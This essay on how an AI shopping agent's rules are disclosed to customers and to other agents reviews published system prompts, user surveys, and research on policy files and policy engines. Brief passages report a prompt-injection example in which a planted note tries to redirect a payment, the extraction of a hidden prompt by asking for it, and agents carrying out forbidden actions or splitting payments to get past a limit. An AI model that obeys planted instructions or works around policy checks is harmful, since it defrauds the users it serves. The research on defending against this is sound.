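If the shop publishes the exact trigger, 2% of the honest customers (194 people) each avoid a $30 loss, perhaps by returning several items together so their refunds aren't held up, for a total gain of $5,820. But 40% of the abusers (120 people) use the number to escape review, costing the shop $80 each, or $9,600 in total.

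The shop could instead publish a general description, such as "we may review accounts with several refunds in a short period". Suppose this keeps 60% of the gain and lets only 10% of the abusers escape.

| What the shop publishes | Gain to honest customers | Loss from abuse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The exact trigger | $5,820 | $9,600 | −$3,780 |
| A general description | $3,492 | $2,400 | $1,092 |

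The general description is the best option, but not by much. If it helped 44 abusers instead of 30, the shop would do better to say nothing. If honest customers lost $50 each instead of $30, publishing the exact trigger would be $100 better than saying nothing, though the general description would still be much better than either. The shop can't know these figures in advance, but it could show the description to some customers for a few months and compare the results.

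The top row also understates the cost of secrecy, because it assumes that the trigger stays secret. Abusers have a motive to find the number and pass it on, while honest customers mostly don't think about it. If half of the 120 would-be evaders learned it anyway, withholding it would cost $4,800, which is more than publishing it would cost, and honest customers still wouldn't know it.

The sum adds the customers' money to the shop's as if it belonged to one person, but saving the shop $80 on one customer doesn't compensate another who loses $30. The sum also leaves out the possibility of a better rule. If staff opened returned parcels to check for the cameras, the shop could tell everyone about the rule without losing money by doing so, although it would have to pay for the inspections.

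Above all, the calculation leaves out any right to know. If a customer is entitled to an explanation when the shop treats her as a possible fraudster, she is entitled to it even if explanations lose the shop money. The law may give her that right, and many people would say she has a moral claim even where it doesn't. The calculation can help the shop choose between two ways of respecting her claim, but it can't show that she has no claim.

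### Sorting the six clauses

The shop should ask whether it could defend each clause in public, as the publicity argument requires, before considering reasons for secrecy. Otherwise it will end up trying to justify hiding a bad rule. Someone other than the clause's author should probably make the decision, since authors rarely think their own rules are indefensible.

| Clause | Decision | What customers would read |
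|---|---|---|
| Refund window | Publish in full | You have 30 days from delivery to ask for a refund |
| Whole orders | Publish in full | Our agent can cancel whole orders but not single items; this doesn't limit your legal right to withdraw |
| $200 check | Publish the gist | A member of staff checks larger refunds, so they take longer |
| Fraud trigger | Publish the gist | We may review accounts with several refunds in a short period |
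| Price floor | Disclose only that it exists | Some suppliers limit the prices our agent can accept |
| Regulator ban | Remove | Nothing, because the rule no longer exists |

The whole-orders clause is secret only by accident, and none of the reasons for secrecy applies to it. A customer who knows about it before buying can place two orders instead of one, which doesn't harm the shop.

It is harder to decide how much to disclose about the $200 check. An honest customer mainly wants to know that a large refund will take longer, so saying only that gives them nearly all of the benefit. Publishing the exact figure could help a dishonest customer split a claim into smaller parts to avoid the check. If the shop later changed its gateway to add up related claims, it could publish the figure too.

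Somebody at the shop first has to read the lens maker's instructions, which may contain other rules. Even a rough figure for the price floor would reveal the shop's bargaining position, so the shop should disclose only that a limit exists.

The regulator ban fails at the start because customers can't exploit knowing that regulators exist, and the ban protects no system, invention, private person or negotiating position. It helps only people who would rather not receive complaints. If the legal team is worried that the agent will give bad legal advice, the team can write a narrower clause: "Don't assess legal claims. If a customer wants to complain, tell them that the privacy notice lists the authorities."

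The shop should also set a date to review each clause it withholds, because reasons for secrecy expire. For instance, when the lens maker stops selling the lens, nobody will have any use for the $340 figure, and the shop can share it with anyone who asks.

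## Telling users the rules

Once the second camera shop has decided what to disclose, it must tell its customers, either by publishing the information or by notifying them when a rule applies. AI developers have put most of their effort into publishing, and they publish very different things.

### What the large developers publish

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and phone apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Each model now has its own page, and some pages have several dated versions. Anthropic also provides the text in a plain format that software can easily compare, and Willison uses this version to keep a public record of every change.

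In September 2026, that record showed a long new passage on copyright in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, although lyrics and poems from before 1929 are allowed. After refusing a request, it must also refuse narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation. It must not draw well-known characters either. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude replies that it can't draw the character because he is Sonic, and offers an invented character instead.

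A user whose request for lyrics fails can therefore look up the rule, but won't find the reason for it there. Willison noticed that the passage appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics, and he doubted it was a coincidence.

Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming agent, or for Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Anthropic also points out that the published prompts don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude.

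Anthropic publishes the prompt for its chatbot but not the one for its programming agent, and OpenAI does almost the reverse. It doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompt, but its programming agent, Codex, is open-source, so anyone can read its instructions. In April 2026 these included an order never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons" and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

Users can sometimes get an unpublished prompt by asking the model for it. In July 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT for the instructions behind its new study mode and got the same text each time, so he concluded it was probably the real prompt.

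OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec in dated editions with a change log. The log for October 2026, for example, lists the move of the side-effects rule to user level. But that edition also contained many small rewordings, and Mowshowitz worked from a separate document comparing the old and new texts. A change log records what the company thought important, so readers who want to judge that for themselves need both full texts.

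xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after unauthorised changes to them had caused two public scandals. By November 2025 its collection covered several versions of Grok and the text that xAI adds when outside programmers use its models. It has had gaps, though. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed instructions that, as Willison found, had never appeared in the published history. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had let its collection lapse by then or he didn't count it.

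| Developer | What anyone can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chat prompts with earlier versions, constitution, usage policy | Prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, the versions used with web search, text added for particular features |
| OpenAI | Model Spec with a change log, usage policies, Codex prompts | ChatGPT's prompts, text added when other companies use its models |
| xAI | Grok prompts (as of November 2025) | Some instructions in use in July 2025 |
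| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Terms of use | Prompts for their leading chat products (as of November 2025) |

Agents are worse documented than chatbots. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published an agent-specific safety document for only four of 30 leading agents, based on information available up to the end of 2025. Leon Staufer, who led the research, says developers tend to describe the safety of the underlying model, although much of what matters comes from the agent's own tools, memory and policies.

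A customer would learn nothing about the camera shop's six clauses from these publications, because the shop wrote or accepted those clauses itself. She can read them only if the shop publishes them.

### What 109 users said they wanted

After their analysis of prompts, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking users. The researchers explained what a system prompt is, showed real examples, and asked what users wanted to know about such prompts, when, and in what form.

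About 68% said they definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% said it depended on the situation. The researchers' 89% figure combines both groups. The people who said it depended mostly wanted to see prompts when the stakes were high, such as in medical or legal questions, or when something had gone wrong. One explained that the AI sometimes refuses an innocent request and "in such a situation I get curious about the system prompt".

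People could choose several moments for disclosure and picked 3.4 on average. They most often chose the first time they used a product (60%), whenever the system changed (55%) and on demand in the settings (55%).

The most popular format was the full prompt, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. Participants chose a format separately for each moment, so these are probably shares of choices rather than of people. Preferences depended heavily on the moment. The full prompt got 47% of choices in the settings, while a summary got 39% at the start of a new chat. That seems sensible, since someone who opens a settings page is looking for detail.

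Most participants wanted transparency even though they could see its dangers. When the researchers listed general arguments against publishing prompts, 73% accepted security risks as a valid concern, 57% accepted misuse, and 40% accepted the use of prompts as political weapons.

These results help in choosing between formats, but they don't measure how many people would read a prompt if they had one. It is easy to say yes to transparency in a survey. The participants had also just spent time learning about system prompts, and 44% of them used AI every day. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences rather than behaviour, and that the results may not apply outside Western countries.

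The sample is also small, at 109 people. Sampling error could move the 89% by about six percentage points in either direction and the 27% by about eight, so the full prompt's lead over the summary may be due to chance.

When people could choose which topics to hear about, they were least interested in deployment and operation, the category that covers tools. This should concern the camera shop, because its whole-orders rule is in a tool description. Few customers would ask to read about the cancellation tool, even though it could cancel an order they wanted to keep.

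### How many people read the rules

Studies that track what people actually read find that few read the terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households visiting the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did left too soon to have read much of it.

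People often miss the rules even when the text is directly in front of them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Nearly everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

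Bakos and colleagues tested the common defence of small print that a seller must offer everyone fair terms if enough shoppers read them and walk away from bad ones. One or two readers in every thousand shoppers is far too few to have that effect. It is also well below the one in a hundred for whom Fuller thought rules were worth publishing.

Still, one reader with an audience can be enough, as Redact was for WhatsApp's help pages. Willison is such a reader for Claude's prompts, but a camera shop with 10,000 customers may never attract one.

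In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against laws that require disclosure. They argue that such laws ask people to read, understand and use technical information about hundreds of unfamiliar decisions, which hardly anyone wants to do. In their view, each notice may be reasonable, but people receive far too many and would usually prefer advice to data.

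Shortening notices may not be enough to inform users. In a 2016 experiment, Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested standard ways of simplifying a privacy notice, including a warning label. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood or on how much personal information they were willing to share.

The evidence for even the favourite example of successful disclosure has weakened. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window in 1998, and economists later credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. When Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in 2019 with better data, the effect disappeared. Southern California had suffered an unusually large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grading began, and neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the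 same apparent improvement.

The critics are right that the average customer won't learn the whole-orders rule from a policy page, however well the shop writes it. Their evidence is mostly about documents people meet before they have a problem, and about laws that require such documents. It applies less to a single sentence that a customer reads just as she is about to cancel an order. It is also no reason to take the page down, since publishing a page takes little effort and a customer in a dispute can go back to it.

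### The garden hose and the missing sentence

An agent could deliver that single sentence, because it is already talking to the customer and often has the rule in its instructions. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh et al., 2026) studies how often agents fail to do this in simulated shops and airlines, where one language model plays the agent and another plays the customer.

In one dialogue, a customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose that she ordered with other things. The shop's system can cancel only a whole order. One version of the agent tells her so, adds that the refund would take five to seven business days, and asks whether she wants to cancel everything or keep the other items. She decides to keep the order.

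The other version of the agent has to write private thoughts before each step. It notes that she wants to cancel the hose and that it should confirm the details with her. Then it asks her to confirm the cancellation and give a reason, but doesn't mention the other items. She replies that she ordered the hose by mistake, so she agrees to a cancellation without knowing what it would include.

Nobody had told this agent to keep the rule secret. The rule was among its instructions, but the private note that Li and colleagues print doesn't mention it either, so the agent may have overlooked the rule rather than decided to leave it out. In either case, the customer wasn't told about the rule.

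Li and colleagues sort the information an agent should volunteer into five categories. The examples below are from the camera shop.

| Category | What the agent tells the customer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State correction | That something she believes is wrong | "That order has already arrived, so it's too late to cancel it" |
| Option | What she can choose between | "You can have a refund or store credit" |
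| Constraint | A rule or limit she probably doesn't know | "I can only cancel whole orders" |
| Consequence | What will happen if she goes ahead | "You'll get $500 back within a week" |
| Proactive retrieval | Useful facts the agent looked up unasked | "This order also includes a lens and a strap" |

Only the constraint is a policy. But a customer who hears the constraint but not what is in her order may not realise what she is about to lose, so a good notice often combines several categories.

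Making agents think privately before each step didn't reliably help them. The researchers tested five models in three settings, and in ten of the fifteen combinations the agent completed fewer tasks with the extra thinking. For example, GPT-4.1's success rate in the shop setting fell from 73% to 66%. More private thinking didn't reliably produce longer replies to the customer either.

### Repairing failed dialogues

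Li and colleagues changed one message in each failed dialogue to find out whether the missing information had caused the failures.

1. They paired a dialogue in which the agent had been forced to think and had failed with a successful one about the same task, in which the agent hadn't used the thinking step. This gave them 214 pairs.
2. They found the agent's last request for a decision before it first changed anything in the shop's or airline's records.
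3. They looked for information that the successful agent had given at that point and the failed one hadn't.
4. A language model worked the missing information into the failed agent's message, and the dialogue continued from there with the same agent and simulated customer.

For comparison, they also tried making the message longer without adding facts, and adding material from the failed agent's private thoughts. In another version, they reran the task until the thinking agent succeeded, then added material from its thoughts in that run.

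| What the researchers added | First change to the records became correct | Whole task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words only | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed agent's own thoughts | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The missing information | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Thoughts from a successful rerun | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing information to the message made the agent's next action correct nearly twice as often as padding the message with extra words. The researchers changed nothing else, so this is good evidence that the omission caused some of the wrong actions, at least in the simulation. State corrections and constraints were missing most often.

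The effect had almost vanished by the end of the dialogue. Telling the customer what she needed to know rescued 20.3% of the failed tasks, while padding rescued 19.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. With one model in the shop setting, padding did much better, at 26% against 12%. Padding contains no new facts, so many of these tasks probably succeeded only because a second attempt sometimes goes better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing information explains only some failures, since an agent can tell the customer everything and still make a mistake later.

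Copying out the agent's private reasoning does not replace a proper notice. The failed agent's thoughts did no better than padding, presumably because they often left out the relevant rule, as in the hose dialogue.

Li and colleagues then tried a simpler remedy. They added one sentence to the agent's system prompt, instructing it to be active and "disclose as much information as possible" about the current state of the records and any changes to them. For agents that had to think first, the share of completed tasks rose from 52.3% to 57.6% with GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1. This reversed roughly all of the harm from forced thinking with GPT-4o and more than half of it with DeepSeek. Agents that hadn't used the thinking step gained 2.8 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with DeepSeek.

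The researchers measured completed tasks in this last test and didn't report how often the agents stated a rule. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need the reminder less. A simulated customer also reads every message to the end, but the evidence on small print suggests that real customers won't.

The camera shop shouldn't copy the sentence verbatim, because an agent told to disclose as much as possible might tell a refund abuser about the fraud trigger. A narrower instruction would be safer: "Before you ask a customer to confirm a cancellation, list every item in the order and say that all of them will be cancelled."

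### Two studies of real people

*Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (J. Nathan Matias, 2019) reports an experiment on telling people the rules in r/science, a Reddit discussion group that had 13 million subscribers. Software randomly chose which discussions would have a message at the top stating the group's rules.

In discussions with the message, newcomers' comments were over eight percentage points more likely to comply with the rules. Newcomer participation was also 70% higher on average. One likely reason is that people who feared harassment felt safer joining in.

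Matias randomized where the message appeared, so he can conclude that it caused these changes. He can't tell which part of the message caused them, because it both stated the rules and presented them as shared and enforced by the community. He measured compliance by what moderators removed, and r/science has unusually active moderators, so the effect might be smaller where nobody enforces the rules.

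Unlike a policy page, the message appeared in the discussion people were about to join, so they didn't have to go elsewhere to find the rules.

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts, including some that moderators had removed with an explanation and some removed without one. People who received explanations had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from software were associated with about as much improvement as explanations from human moderators, which is encouraging for a shop that wants its agent to give the explanations.

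This result is a correlation. Moderators chose who got an explanation, and they may have more often chosen people who seemed to have made an honest mistake and would probably have behaved better afterwards anyway. Communities that explain their removals may also be better run in other ways. The researchers used statistical controls for some such differences, but only assigning explanations at random would remove the rest.

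The evidence is therefore stronger for stating a rule before someone acts than for explaining it afterwards. The argument from contestation still supports explanations even if they change nobody's behaviour, and EU law already requires them when a platform removes a post.

Neither study involved customers of an AI agent. A shopper needs to know the whole-orders rule to avoid a bad decision, but she has nothing to obey, unlike a Reddit user who can choose to follow a rule about insults. The shop can reasonably borrow only Matias's placement of the notice and method of testing it.

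### What a model may say about its instructions

A customer who suspects a hidden rule can also ask the agent. The agent's answer depends on the operator's instructions and on how the developer trained the model to treat them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators keep a system prompt confidential. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI says the model generally shouldn't reveal the exact wording of an operator's instructions. If a user asks about them, the model may decline to answer but shouldn't lie or pretend not to know. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse to share a system prompt, but its honesty rules forbid Claude to deny that it has one.

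The companies also agree that a user should know when the model isn't doing what she asked. OpenAI's 2025 edition tells the model to be open about not complying, though it needn't always give its reasons. Anthropic's constitution includes a similar rule in a short list of user protections that operators can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

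OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in how firmly their rules bind operators. OpenAI's 2025 edition placed its general rule against misleading users at user level, so an operator's explicit instruction could outrank it. The October 2026 edition makes honesty and transparency one of its five main values but keeps the same ranking of instructions. Anthropic requires every operator to accept its minimum rules.

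Suppose the shop had kept its regulator ban and built its agent on Claude. A customer asks where she can complain about how the shop uses her data. The agent could follow the ban and still meet the minimum by answering, "I can't help with complaints to outside bodies." That answer reveals little, but she would learn from it that such complaints exist and that she should look elsewhere. The law sometimes requires more than this minimum.

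The minimum helps a customer much less if, like the locked-out WhatsApp users, she doesn't know what to ask. If she asks only how long the shop keeps her data, the agent can answer fully without mentioning regulators.

Both companies' rules cover some omissions of this kind. Under OpenAI's 2025 edition, withholding information on purpose is misleading if the information would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer relevant information by default, but accepts that an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. Under either document, an operator can probably steer an agent away from a subject if the operator has a legitimate reason and the agent doesn't lie.

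A minimum disclosure rule that covered omissions would be hard to write. An agent that listed every topic it was told not to raise would be tiresome, and most of the list would be about competitors and jokes. A more practical rule would cover only omissions that affect a customer's rights or money, and would require the operator, not the agent, to disclose them in a notice.

### Moment, format and wording for the shop

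The camera shop should publish one short page of rules, with the date of each change and a link to earlier versions. Few customers will read it, so the shop shouldn't spend much on its design. The page is for customers in a dispute, journalists and cautious buyers of expensive lenses, who all want the exact words. A two-line summary at the top would suit everyone else.

Everything a customer needs in order to make a decision should also reach her when she makes it.

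| Clause | When to tell the customer | What to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Refund window | When the parcel arrives, and when she asks about a refund | "You can ask for a refund until June 14." |
| Whole orders | Before she pays, and again before she confirms a cancellation | "I can only cancel this whole order, including the lens and the strap. Shall I go ahead?" |
| $200 check | When the agent passes her refund to a person | "A colleague checks larger refunds. You'll hear from us by Thursday." |
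| Fraud trigger | When the review starts | "We're reviewing your account because of several recent refunds. You can add information here." |
| Price floor | When she makes an offer below it | "I can't accept that. The supplier limits the prices I can agree to." |
| Complaints (replacing the regulator ban) | When she disputes an answer about her data | "You can complain to a data-protection authority. Our privacy notice lists them." |

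Where possible, the wording gives her the result of the rule. "Until June 14" is more useful than "within 30 days of delivery" because she doesn't have to remember when the parcel came. Naming the lens and the strap shows her what "whole order" means in her case. The notices about the refund check and the account review also include the next step, which is mostly what an honest customer wants to know. Each refusal of an offer does reveal a little about the price floor, as any refusal based on a secret limit will.

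If a store only cancels whole orders, it needs to tell the customer at checkout, when she can still split her purchase into two orders. It needs to tell her again when she asks to cancel, because by then she can only cancel the whole order or keep all of it.

The shop shouldn't rely on the model to give the second notice. Its engineers could make the cancellation tool show a confirmation screen that lists the items, and have the tool do nothing until the customer presses a button. The agent can still explain the rule in conversation, but the customer will see it even if the agent leaves it out. Ordinary software can also work out the refund date and put it in an email.

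The shop can test the notices its agent must give by running a small version of Matias's experiment. It could show the checkout notice to a random half of its customers for three months, then compare how many in each half later try to cancel a single item. If the numbers are the same, people aren't noticing the message, and the shop should move or reword it before adding more notices.

The agent should give notices sparingly. If a customer returns a $150 flash on the third day and has had no other refunds, neither the $200 check nor the fraud trigger applies, so the agent can pay her without a notice.

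## Telling AI agents the rules

The camera shop's agent can give customers these notices only if somebody has told it the rules. It must also follow the courier's rules when it tracks a parcel, and a customer may send her own agent to deal with the shop. Researchers have proposed giving agents the rules in a file that accompanies an operator's agent, in a file that websites publish for visiting agents, or in a download at the start of each session.

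### Policy Cards: a file that travels with the agent

The Policy Cards that Mavračić proposed are files in JSON, a text format that both people and software can read. Each card has ten sections, and the most important holds the action rules, which have these fields:

| Field | What it contains | Example from a bank's payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who is acting | The agent |
| Action | What it wants to do | Start a payment |
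| Resource | What it would act on | The payment |
| Condition | When the rule applies | The risk score is 0.70 or more |
| Effect | Allow, deny or require escalation | Require escalation |

A separate section lists obligations, which are things the agent must do as part of the job, such as telling a customer about fees or recording her consent. An exception overrides a rule for a limited time and must include a justification and the name of whoever approved it. In a medical example, staff at a remote clinic can override the triage rules for 12 hours if two people approve. The card also has a version number and can have start and end dates, so an agent can tell whether its copy has expired.

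Before acting, the agent should check that the rules permit the action, that it can meet the obligations, and that the card applies where and when the agent is working.

Mavračić also wrote a program that checks cards for missing fields, impossible dates and unknown effects, but it can't check whether the rules cover every case. The paper includes three of the bank's rules. One allows low-risk payments of up to £2,000 to people the customer has paid before, one escalates payments of £1,000 or more to new payees, and one denies payments with serious problems, such as a failed identity check. None covers a low-risk £500 payment to a new payee. The full card may cover this case, but an agent with only these three rules would have to guess unless the bank had set a default.

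### agent-permissions.json: a file for visiting agents

Since 1994, websites have used a text file called robots.txt to tell search engines' crawlers which pages not to visit. That was enough for software that only fetched pages, but an agent may also fill in forms, send messages and buy things. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar file for agents, called agent-permissions.json.

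An agent looks for the file at a fixed location on the site. A page can also link to its own version, which then replaces the general one for that page. The file has four parts:

- Metadata, which includes the date of the last update.
- Resource rules, which cover particular buttons, links and forms.
- Action guidelines, which are instructions in ordinary language.
- Pointers to an interface (API) that agents can use instead of clicking through the site.

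A resource rule names an action, the part of the page it concerns, and whether agents may do it. It can add a rate limit, such as ten clicks an hour, or require a person to confirm. If the second camera shop published a file for its customers' agents, the rule for its cancellation button might be:

```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#cancel-order",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
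}
```

A customer's agent could then cancel her order only after she confirmed. But she still wouldn't know that the shop cancels only whole orders, so the shop would need an action guideline too. Guidelines start with a word such as MUST or SHOULD NOT, and this one could read: "MUST tell the customer, before cancelling, that every item in the order will be cancelled."

The agent's software handles the two kinds of rule differently. The program that controls its browser can check each click against the resource rules and block any that break them, regardless of the model's output. The guidelines go into the model's prompt, and the model might not follow them. Marro and colleagues have written a software library for this and a tool that generates the file from a site owner's plain-English instructions.

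Checking rules in the browser also helps because OpenAI's chain of command gives no authority to text from a web page. If the browser applies the courier's rate limit, the model doesn't have to decide whether to trust it. The shop still has to decide how much authority to give the wording of the courier's guidelines.

### Downloading the rules at the start of a session

*Policy Provision and Governance Inheritance from an Organisational Identity Substrate* (Morrison, 2026) describes an AI agent that collects its organisation's rules each time it starts work. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Morrison submitted it as an individual, and the task force hasn't endorsed it. The current draft is dated October 21, 2026, and expires in April 2027.

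The process has three steps.

1. Resolve: the agent's software finds out which policy server to use. It looks first in the internet's domain name system (DNS), then in a file in the project it is working on, then in a setting on the computer.
2. Retrieve: it logs in on behalf of the person it works for and downloads a handbook, a list of standard procedures, a set of "enforcement gates" and an address for sending audit records.
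3. Apply: it turns the gates into checks on the agent's tool calls and supplies the handbook as advice.

All three steps have to finish before the agent acts on its first request. If one fails, the session doesn't start.

Each gate has an identifier, a trigger, an action and an explanation, and may have a scope that limits where it applies. The action is to block the tool call, ask a person to confirm it, or allow and record it. The agent receives the required explanation when the gate takes effect. The explanation should be clear enough for the agent to pass on to its user without contacting the server again.

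The shop would have trouble writing its $200 rule this way. The draft's basic triggers match a tool's name, a file path, text in a command or the number of inputs, and none compares amounts of money. The shop could invent a trigger for amounts, but the draft advises agents to ignore triggers they don't understand. An agent that ignored the amount trigger but still matched the refund tool's name would ask for confirmation of every refund, even one for $5.

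Morrison reports that its live server provides the list of procedures and accepts audit records but doesn't yet offer the handbook or the gates in the specified form. It also reports that no agent session has used the start-up process.

Salesforce, a business software company, has a simpler version that customers can try. According to Salesforce's *Guide Agent Behavior with AI Governance Policies (Developer Preview)*, the company's programming agent fetches the organisation's active policies for each session. Users can read the policies, and the agent can cite the relevant one if someone asks why it wrote code a certain way. But the policies are only instructions in the system prompt, and Salesforce doesn't check that the model followed them.

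If the download fails, Salesforce's agent carries on without any policies. That is probably acceptable for rules about coding style, but a refund agent shouldn't start work without its rules unless a policy engine will enforce the important ones anyway.

### Following a $240 refund

The shop's $200 check could look like this as an entry for its own agent:

```json
{
  "id": "AR-REFUND-CHECK",
  "version": "1.2.0",
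  "valid_from": "2026-05-20T00:00:00Z",
  "subject": "refund_agent",
  "action": "pay_refund",
  "resource": "order",
  "condition": "amount_usd > 200",
  "effect": "require_escalation",
  "obligations": ["do not split the refund"],
  "customer_text": "A colleague checks larger refunds."
}
```

Most of the fields come from Policy Cards, although a real card keeps the version, dates and obligations in separate sections. The last field is an addition that gives the shop's agent a version of the rule it can repeat to customers, because the shop decided not to publish the exact figure.

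Suppose a customer returns a lens that cost $240.

1. The agent read the entry when the chat began, so it can warn her straight away that a colleague will check the refund.
2. It asks the policy engine for permission to pay $240.
3. The engine looks up the order itself, confirms the amount and finds that the rule applies.
4. It holds the payment and returns the decision below.
5. The agent sends the case to staff and tells the customer when to expect an answer.
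6. A member of staff approves the refund, the agent asks again, and the engine lets the payment through.

```json
{
  "decision": "require_escalation",
  "rule_id": "AR-REFUND-CHECK",
  "rule_version": "1.2.0",
  "reason": "Staff must approve refunds above $200.",
  "obligations": ["do not split the refund"],
  "next_step": "request_review",
  "customer_text": "A colleague checks larger refunds."
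}
```

With only "payment failed", the agent would have to guess the reason. But giving the reason also suggests a workaround to an agent trying to help: paying $120 twice. The entry therefore forbids splitting the payment, though the shop would do better to have the engine add up refunds on the same order.

The third and sixth steps follow the policy engine that Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues built and tested in *LEANGUARD* (2026). The engine takes facts from the shop's own records, so an agent can't get a payment through just by saying the customer agreed to it. Each confirmation is valid once, for one exact action. By the same logic, staff approval for $240 wouldn't cover $260. When the engine refuses a call, it returns the rules the call failed, the evidence and a plain-English hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

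Other research systems return similar information. In *MetaPermit* (2026), Ma, Hariri and colleagues write a message for each rule in advance. In their example, Alice asks her agent to repay Bob $1,500, but an attacker, Eve, has planted a note instructing it to pay her instead. The engine blocks the payment and warns that the recipient doesn't match Alice's request, and the agent then pays Bob. The system in *Environment Steering* (2026) also tells the agent which data it should have used.

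An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, which then needs the same rules. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose passing the obligations along with the task and never giving the second agent more authority than the first. They present this as an architecture and haven't tested it.

### Agents that know a rule and break it

Agents follow simple rules well in short tasks. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, gave agents a list of the tools they could use for each task. The researchers ran 97 short tasks with each of four models, and the agents tried to use a forbidden tool only once.

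Customer service is harder, because whether an action is allowed often depends on what has already happened in the conversation. Researchers often test this with τ²-bench, a set of simulated airline, shop and telecom tasks in which the agent has a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran each task four times with GPT 5.4. With the policy alone, the agent succeeded in all four runs on 42% of tasks. When a second model tracked the conversation and gave the agent the next step the policy required, that share rose to 62%. The agent had the rules in both cases, so some of its failures came from not applying them at the right moment.

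Telecom improved most, from 19% to 61%. However, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) left telecom out of its tests because the best published agents already scored above 98% on it. The low starting score may therefore reflect the model and set-up more than the difficulty of the rules.

An earlier system by the same team gave the agent similar advice on airline tasks. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

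Most of these tests measure whether the agent finished the task, not whether it obeyed the policy. An agent can pay the right refund without getting the required confirmation, and the shop's records will still look correct. *PROBE* (2026) therefore measures compliance separately. For *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) had to relabel 388 test runs because the original success checks couldn't establish that agents had met every obligation.

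Sankar and colleagues gave five small Qwen models the written policies from τ²-bench, let them work without a policy engine, and counted the violations. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%), but this count covers only rules that software could check. The largest model also checked all the runs, including its own, against the full written policy and flagged 9.7% of them, though it made some mistakes. It had only 27 billion parameters, so the leading models might follow the policies better.

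### What a reason adds to a refusal

Explaining a refusal seems to help agents a little. Ma and colleagues took 70 cases in which their engine was likely to refuse something and reran them with three kinds of response. The percentages below cover only the runs with at least one refusal.

| What the agent received | Still finished the user's task | Had a second refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | 50.0% | 56.3% |
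| "Tool call denied" | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| Nothing | 34.9% | 76.7% |

With so few runs, the difference in finished tasks could be partly luck. All the runs also used one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

Sankar and colleagues ran a larger test. When their engine gave reasons for blocking calls, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, because agents less often repeated a call that had just failed. The number of refused actions that agents corrected by meeting the missing requirement, such as looking up the customer first, rose from 34 to 48. That is an increase from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions, which is unlikely to be chance. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could easily be chance.

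Many of those actions should never have gone through, so the 9.1% figure is not as poor as it sounds. If an airline doesn't refund a certain ticket, an agent whose refund request is refused should tell the customer rather than look for another way to pay her.

Explaining a refusal helps an agent least when the rule is wrong. In Tiffany and colleagues' system, a model writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts, and the engine returns feedback when it blocks an action. On long tasks, the agent got past 84% of the blocks within one retry. On short tasks, it followed only 17 of 54 refused calls with an allowed one. Most of those refusals blocked the one action the task required, and the policies contained errors, such as requiring "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". An agent can't correct such an error by rereading the explanation, so it needs a way to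 report a bad rule to a person.

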